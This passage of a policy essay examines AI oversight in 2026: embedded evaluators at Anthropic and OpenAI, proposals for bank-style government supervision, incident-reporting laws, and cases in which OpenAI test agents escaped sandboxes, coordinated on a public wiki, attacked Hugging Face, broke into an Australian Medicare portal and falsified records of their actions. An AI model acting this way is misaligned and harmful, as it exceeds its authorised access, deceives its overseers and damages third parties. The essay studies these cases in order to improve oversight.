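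The number of environments checked in step 4 also affects the chance of catching a leak. If 5% of environments leak, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one leak (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. Finding rarer faults requires larger samples or an automatic check of every environment.

### Outsiders with desks and laptops

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Six days later Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and in October it gave a METR team access much like an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers; Transluce, which will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests; and Goodfire,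 which analyses what happens inside models.

The table compares the terms, which come mainly from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) and the passages from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements that Mowshowitz quotes.

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
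|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people | A team led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Apollo: six people for four months; Transluce: six weeks at first |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Testing models and safeguards, assessing alignment | A defined task for each, such as METR's study of one training run |
| Contact with employees | Staff may share information as with a colleague, with set exceptions | Direct conversations planned | Apollo: pre-approved employees; others only after telling OpenAI |
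| Internal messages | Internal systems roughly as for Anthropic's own risk staff | Details unsettled in September | No access to Slack, the company's messaging tool |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | More limited than METR's as of October | Apollo: two reports; Transluce: nothing on models used only internally |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance; METR may criticise them | Details unsettled in September | Apollo: confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
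| Funding | METR takes no payment | Anthropic pays | METR takes no payment |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the broadest in the table, but customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models are off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries the design could leak because evaluators may also work for competitors, though the company says it will generally try to share such details when a question really requires them. Anthropic has separated the six evaluators from METR staff who work with the company on other projects.

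During negotiations over the terms, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Anthropic became more flexible during the talks, a person familiar with them told Reuters.

### Accenture's independence

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold Anthropic's shares or depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture meets that standard less well than METR does. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays directly for Accenture's work. The two companies were also already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude so that Accenture could help other companies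 adopt it. A damaging finding about Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books. Most of these audits are presumably honest, but the Wirecard case showed what can happen when an auditor trusts a client too much. Accenture knows how businesses use AI, which a small research group might not, and it can supply far more people. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic says that public money or a shared fund should eventually pay for evaluators. Until then, criticism of Anthropic in Accenture's reports will deserve more weight than reassurance to Anthropic's customers.

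METR relies on donations and, according to its *Featured Research*, takes no payment from developers for its assessments. It still needs developers' permission to conduct them.

### What METR has found at Anthropic

In its other reviews at Anthropic, METR uses deep access to test the company's own risk reports, much as internal auditors test a risk department's reports to the board.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic said there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

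In August, Anthropic published a risk report covering the models it had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement was more serious than the previous one because such a threshold is useful only if the company notices when its models reach it.

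On the same day, 5 November, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people had worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

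METR could also discount weak evidence from inside the company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these estimates very little weight because employees had answered quickly and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

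Ajeya Cotra of METR drew a stronger conclusion from her colleagues' report. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her as saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood relative to that policy.

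Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up, which would increase the risks METR is worried about.

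His second reason is good but hard to separate from the first, because almost anything that explains a developer's speed would also help its competitors. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. McCandlish also said that this assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators' work, and it began two months before Anthropic announced the evaluators' terms. It therefore can't show how Anthropic will use its narrower right to redact under the October agreement.

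### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators station inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The company concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

Internal auditors and embedded evaluators can both read internal documents, talk to staff and watch decisions as people make them. An investigator who arrives after an accident, as METR's researchers did at OpenAI in August, has to reconstruct what happened from whatever the company hands over.

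Anthropic chose METR and set the limits on what it may see. Unlike a bank supervisor, METR has no power to demand information or order corrections, so its influence depends on publication. Redactions therefore weaken METR more than secrecy weakens bank supervisors, who can act on findings they never publish.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people are too few. He says that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that METR's staff could spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is probably right that they will have to leave much of the company unexamined. But a small team that chooses its questions well could find more than a large one that works through a checklist. JPMorgan had full-time examiners on its premises in 2012, and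 they still overlooked the breaches in the reports they received.

### Altman's promise and OpenAI's terms

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but critics say OpenAI's agreements provide much less. In the NPR story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read Slack. She argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

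OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right about the promise, since an employee who couldn't read internal messages or speak freely to colleagues would struggle to do most jobs. But narrow assessments can still be useful. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. A similar study in May might have shown how serious the early signs of the July intrusion were. OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is smaller than METR proposed. A second study, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends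 on agreement about what it will cover.

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for working against OpenAI's safeguards, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are relevant to the dangers that appeared in July, but they are mostly about models. Much of what went wrong at OpenAI was a failure of communication, in which one team's observation did not reach the leaders who needed it.

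Apollo's publication terms would make such a failure harder to report. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. But suppose an employee told Apollo that a team had seen a warning months earlier and nobody had passed it on. If there were no written record, OpenAI could prevent publication by declining to confirm the story. Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

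Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. It could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't much of an outside check on the company.

### Three dismissals

In October OpenAI fired three safety employees. According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved with METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and the ostensible reason for firing them was that they had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that conducted the inquiry.

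The former employees say that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's promise. Korbak called it "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate for what Altman had already promised publicly, and nobody had a good answer.

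Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were justified. OpenAI has to protect confidential information even when it works with evaluators, and people who have lost their jobs may judge their former employer harshly. But whatever their reason, the dismissals could discourage other employees from helping evaluators. Employees who aren't on Apollo's approved list also know that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with them. In October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, which would allow employees to report a problem without their managers learning who reported it.

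## Government supervision of AI developers

METR and the other embedded evaluators can work inside Anthropic and OpenAI only with the companies' permission, which a government supervisor would not need. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues that governments should oversee these companies much as they oversee banks, with officials who can see internal information and use their judgement about what to do with it.

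Wills recommends supervising an industry only when supervision can achieve the aim, no other kind of regulation can, and the aim matters more than the dangers of giving officials discretion. He sets out these conditions in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind his argument.

He thinks frontier AI meets all three. Detailed rules would soon be out of date, and many of the most serious risks are still speculative, so strict rules now could block useful work without preventing any harm. Supervisors could learn how the companies operate, watch for problems and intervene more firmly if any arose.

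The events of 2026 support him on the first condition. OpenAI's leaders did not know in June what one of their own teams had seen in May, so a safety document they published that month could have been sincere and still wrong. The evidence from banking on the third condition is mixed. American savings and loans took more risk when their supervisors left, but Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors saw its problems and acted too late. The second condition is partly a matter of values, and someone who thinks catastrophic risks from AI are remote will reasonably want officials to have less discretion.

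### The powers a supervisor would need

Wills would start with a law that forbids certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. The developer would then send regular reports on its activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could also read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at any level.

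At first, government supervisors would mostly spread good practice between companies. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, order changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence. They would also learn about models that a company uses only internally, which matters because the intrusions of 2026 happened during tests and research.

If such a supervisor had been visiting OpenAI in June, an examiner who asked only senior managers about the hacking tests might have heard that the test environment was isolated, because those managers believed it was. The Bank of England made the same mistake of relying on senior managers when it supervised Barings. An examiner who talked to the engineers might have heard about the message board, and one who asked who was reading the agents' reasoning would have learned that hardly anyone was. The attack took two and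 a half days, which was too short for an examiner to stop it, but in the weeks before, a supervisor could have told OpenAI to monitor the tests or suspend them.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes the power to stop a system. It argues that companies currently build the systems and make the decisions, while outside evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything. It calls for a supervisor with authority to stop a system, a named person responsible for every consequential decision, and published figures for how long a developer takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. As a first step, it asks companies only to publish their answers on these points, and it notes that banking supervision also began by agreement before statutes made it binding.

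### Judging risk without a capital ratio

Bank supervisors can compare a bank's capital with its assets and act when the ratio falls too low. There is no agreed equivalent for AI, and developers' tests can miss a danger, as they did with Claude Mythos 5. A supervisor who ordered a delay based on these tests would have trouble explaining why this model was too dangerous when the last one was not, and the company would have trouble contesting the order.

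Measures of risk can mislead bank supervisors too, so the contrast between banking and AI is smaller than it looks. Silicon Valley Bank reported ample capital until shortly before it failed, and JPMorgan halved a measured risk by changing the model. Bank supervisors spend much of their time on how a bank manages risk. An AI supervisor could do the same using facts that are easy to count, such as the share of test environments that somebody outside the testing team checked for a route to the internet, or the time staff took to stop a test after the last serious alarm.

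Like all process checks, these questions could miss a dangerous model, but they would have exposed the faults behind the known intrusions. The lack of a risk measure is therefore a strong argument against fixed limits on how dangerous a model may be, but only a weak argument against inspections by officials. It also means orders to stop or delay should come with written reasons and a quick appeal, because Wills himself lists arbitrary decisions among the dangers.

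### Finding the officials

Governments would struggle even more than developers' own audit departments to hire qualified people, because AI companies pay far more. Wills replies that public agencies can offer meaningful work and real authority instead of high salaries. That will attract some people, though probably fewer than the companies' pay does.

Supervising AI developers would take a small number of people. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight most important American bank groups. Teams of that size for six AI developers would total 90 to 120 people. The developers could pay for their own supervision, since financial regulators commonly charge the firms they oversee.

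Some governments have begun to hire technical staff to oversee AI. In 2025 California's attorney general announced plans to recruit an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that he was later building an AI oversight programme. Britain is further ahead. When Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in spring 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was the only European authority able to test it directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

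### Capture and security

Wills accepts that supervisors may become too deferential to the companies, especially if they hope to work there later. Supervisors would also depend on the companies' experts to explain the technology, which would give those experts many chances to persuade them that a worrying result is normal.

Governments also have a financial reason to be lenient with AI developers. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to budget projections, the money helped turn the state's deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. Germany had much less at stake when BaFin sided with Wirecard. California still sued OpenAI, so dependence on an industry does not always prevent enforcement.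 But examiners who meet the same company every week face different pressures than an attorney general who brings one public case.

No supervisory design can rule out regulatory capture, in which supervisors come to favor the companies they oversee. Agencies can rotate their staff and make them wait before joining a company they supervised, but both measures reduce expertise, which is already scarce. Supervisors from more than one jurisdiction would help if they collected their own evidence, because differences between their findings could reveal leniency, as differences between state and federal bank examiners' findings did.

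Supervisors would also hold secrets that others might try to steal. Wills wants strong security, but copying less information would also limit what could be stolen. For most purposes, officials could read a developer's records at the developer's offices without examining how its models are designed.

### Burdens on smaller firms

Supervision has fixed costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that responding to a supervisor's requests costs any company $10 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it, and a start-up with $50 million would spend 20%. A law that applied to both would protect the large developer from competition.

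The usual reply is to exempt small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or their uses. Regulating by developer suits supervision well because supervisors examine how a company makes decisions, and it would cover few companies.

A size threshold for supervision leaves gaps. As training gets cheaper, smaller firms will be able to build models that only the largest can build today. Irregular, a contractor whose faulty test environment let several developers' models attack real organisations, would probably fall below any sensible threshold too. A supervisor could still oversee it indirectly by asking each of its customers who had checked the environment. Wills warns that supervision tends to grow in scope, so legislators would need to write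 the threshold into the law.

### Capital reserves and shared warnings

Another idea is to make developers hold a reserve against the harm they might cause, as banks hold capital against losses. It is hard to decide how much to require. Suppose a testing programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage. The average cost is $20 million a year, which a large developer could easily set aside, but a reserve of that size would cover only 0.1% of the damage. To choose a figure between $20 million and the full $20 billion, a regulator would have to know how likely the harm is, and nobody does. Money would also be poor compensation for some of the harms people fear most.

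Proposals for sector-wide warning systems look more practical. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Kolt, Brass and others, proposes that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. Anthropic searched its old test records only after OpenAI's disclosure in July, and a short notice from OpenAI in May might have prompted that search weeks earlier. However, a company will share less if it expects each notice to lead to a lawsuit, so a warning system works better when early notices have some legal protection.

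### What the laws require

As of December 2026, no government has the full set of powers Wills describes. The table compares the main laws with the European Union's code of practice, a voluntary document that signatories use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | Access to internal records | Incident reports | Published documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office can demand documents and test models | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Summary of training content |
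| EU code of practice | Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Summaries, where needed |
| California's SB 53 | No routine inspection; the largest developers send summaries of risks from internal use | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Safety framework and a report on each new model |
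| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No routine inspection | Within 72 hours | Safety framework |

The EU code also requires signatories to assign people to own each serious risk, to support and monitor those owners, to oversee the whole process, and to give assurance that it works. This resembles the three lines model, and internal audit is one way to provide the assurance. If a company followed the code properly, an engineer who saw agents on a forbidden message board would know whom to tell.

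SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must tell directors about those reports at least quarterly. This process might have brought the two OpenAI employees' warning about monitoring to the board. But an employee must have reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe or a breach of the law, and a worry about monitoring might not qualify.

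Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California has also passed auditing laws. Auditors can see a company's internal records, but officials see mainly what the auditors report. The White House accord with AI companies is voluntary and gives officials no legal right to see records or receive reports.

### The EU's first requests

Until August 2026, European officials relied on AI developers to cooperate voluntarily. In May, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not given the Commission access to Mythos, according to The Decoder. EU officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the EU about their July disclosures before making them public, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*.

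The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and first used them later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of binding requests. One set covered model safety and security, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release, and reportedly went to some of the most advanced developers. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The Office can fine companies for incomplete or misleading answers, and it can evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough.

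In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, but would not say when the report arrived. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that four outside researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used the site as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. The researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. The wiki was public, so anyone checking its recent changes in May could have seen the activity.

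On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents but that her officials had no overall picture. They had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. She described formal investigations only as a possibility.

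Nearly four months after the Hugging Face attack, the most powerful AI regulator was still asking how many incidents there had been. It had held its powers for only three of those months, and asking for information is a sensible first step. But written questions can reveal only what a company knows about itself.

### The Medicare portal

An Australian case shows what happens when no law sets a deadline. On 18 June 2026 (the morning of 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal belonged to Services Australia, which runs Medicare.

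Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The table uses Australian dates.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review of old runs | 54 |
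| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia at an address for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the e-mail in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security authorities learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI wrote that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and that it had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. The company found no sign that the model had reached patient records or personal information.

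For the first 54 days, nobody had noticed. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew of a vulnerability in a government server and Services Australia did not, and anyone else who found it could have used it in that time. The government's own delay was shorter but also avoidable, since the senior offices did not hear until nine days after OpenAI's e-mail.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman did not attend (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Kwon said the company had waited because it first wanted to understand more of the facts. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the e-mail (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). By then the company had confirmed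 that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five Australian government websites, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

Kwon said nobody had called a minister because staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now notifies victims even when it doesn't fully understand what happened. The company had told New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours, which Kwon credited to new real-time monitoring of models. That is much faster than 83 days, but a single case reported during a scandal is a weak test of the new approach.

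Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, which Australia is considering, because it would set clear expectations. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under laws that apply to any business. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition, partly because it allegedly misled the public about how safely it tested its models, and of creating a public nuisance. The complaint says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and that it broke its own internal policies.

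It also discloses that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He has a point, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have all had intrusions. But Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic (TheWrap, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). OpenAI's agents also caused the largest known attack, and other companies' failures would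 not excuse misleading statements if OpenAI made them.

The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to take away profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than OpenAI says it spends in a day reviewing old records for similar incidents. Lawyers may count violations in ways that produce a much larger sum, but an order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more.

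The complaint's account of the investigation shows that an enforcement lawyer has much less access to a company's records than a supervisor would. Bonta's office served a subpoena in October. According to the complaint, OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Either way, the state was still arguing about documents four months after the attack. A resident examiner with a right to read them could have asked for them in July.

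California had tried to shape OpenAI's internal controls before its attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating the company over the Hugging Face hack. When Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he signed an agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. It is harder to check whether the committee's members learn of problems in time than to require a committee.

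The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states seeking answers about the attack, and the Federal Trade Commission has its own inquiry. These inquiries may uncover what happened and deter other companies, but they began after the harm was done.

### Which signals OpenAI would have had to report

The table applies the reporting laws to OpenAI's own timeline. It gives the latest date for a report under each law, assuming that the event was reportable and that the reporting period began when staff knew about it. The EU column uses the code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. New York's law was not in force, so its column is hypothetical.

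| What OpenAI knew | When | New York, 72 hours | EU code, 5 days | California, 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents use a message board and reach the internet | Late May | Early June | Early June | Mid-June |
| Suspicious activity traced to a hacking test | 27 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| Agents take over an internal service | 5 July | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| Its agents attacked Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |
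| An agent broke into the Medicare portal | By 12 August | 15 August | 17 August | 27 August |

The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. A report on the events of 5 July would have reached regulators in New York or Brussels only one to three days earlier, and to prevent the attack, an official would have had to understand it and call OpenAI at once. California's reporting deadline fell a week after the attack ended.

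OpenAI probably had no clear duty to report any of the first three events. California's SB 53 mainly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have thought in June that the activity was that serious. In July, agents falsified some records of their actions, which comes close to the deception the law covers. New York's law largely follows California's definitions.

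The EU code is broader because it includes serious cyberattacks. The takeover of 5 July might have qualified, and the attack on Hugging Face almost certainly would have, if the rules covered the models involved. But the AI Act's duties apply to models offered in the EU, so OpenAI could argue that they did not cover an unreleased test model. The AI Office also could not have enforced a deadline in July. OpenAI disclosed the attack a day after discovering its role, sooner than any of the three deadlines would have required.

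The laws would have made less difference in the Medicare case than the dates suggest. A report to regulators in the EU, California or New York would not have alerted Services Australia to the hole it needed to close, and none of the three regimes requires a developer to notify a foreign victim directly.

Reporting deadlines also start only when a company recognizes that an incident has occurred. OpenAI did not understand the significance of the May activity until July, according to a UN scientific panel cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues. A developer that examines its records less carefully will discover fewer incidents and have to file fewer reports. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring reports of near misses, such as any unapproved connection from a sealed test, whether or not it caused harm. Officials would receive many reports of harmless events, but they could manage 80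 from one developer, and the report from late May would have given them about six weeks' warning before the attack.
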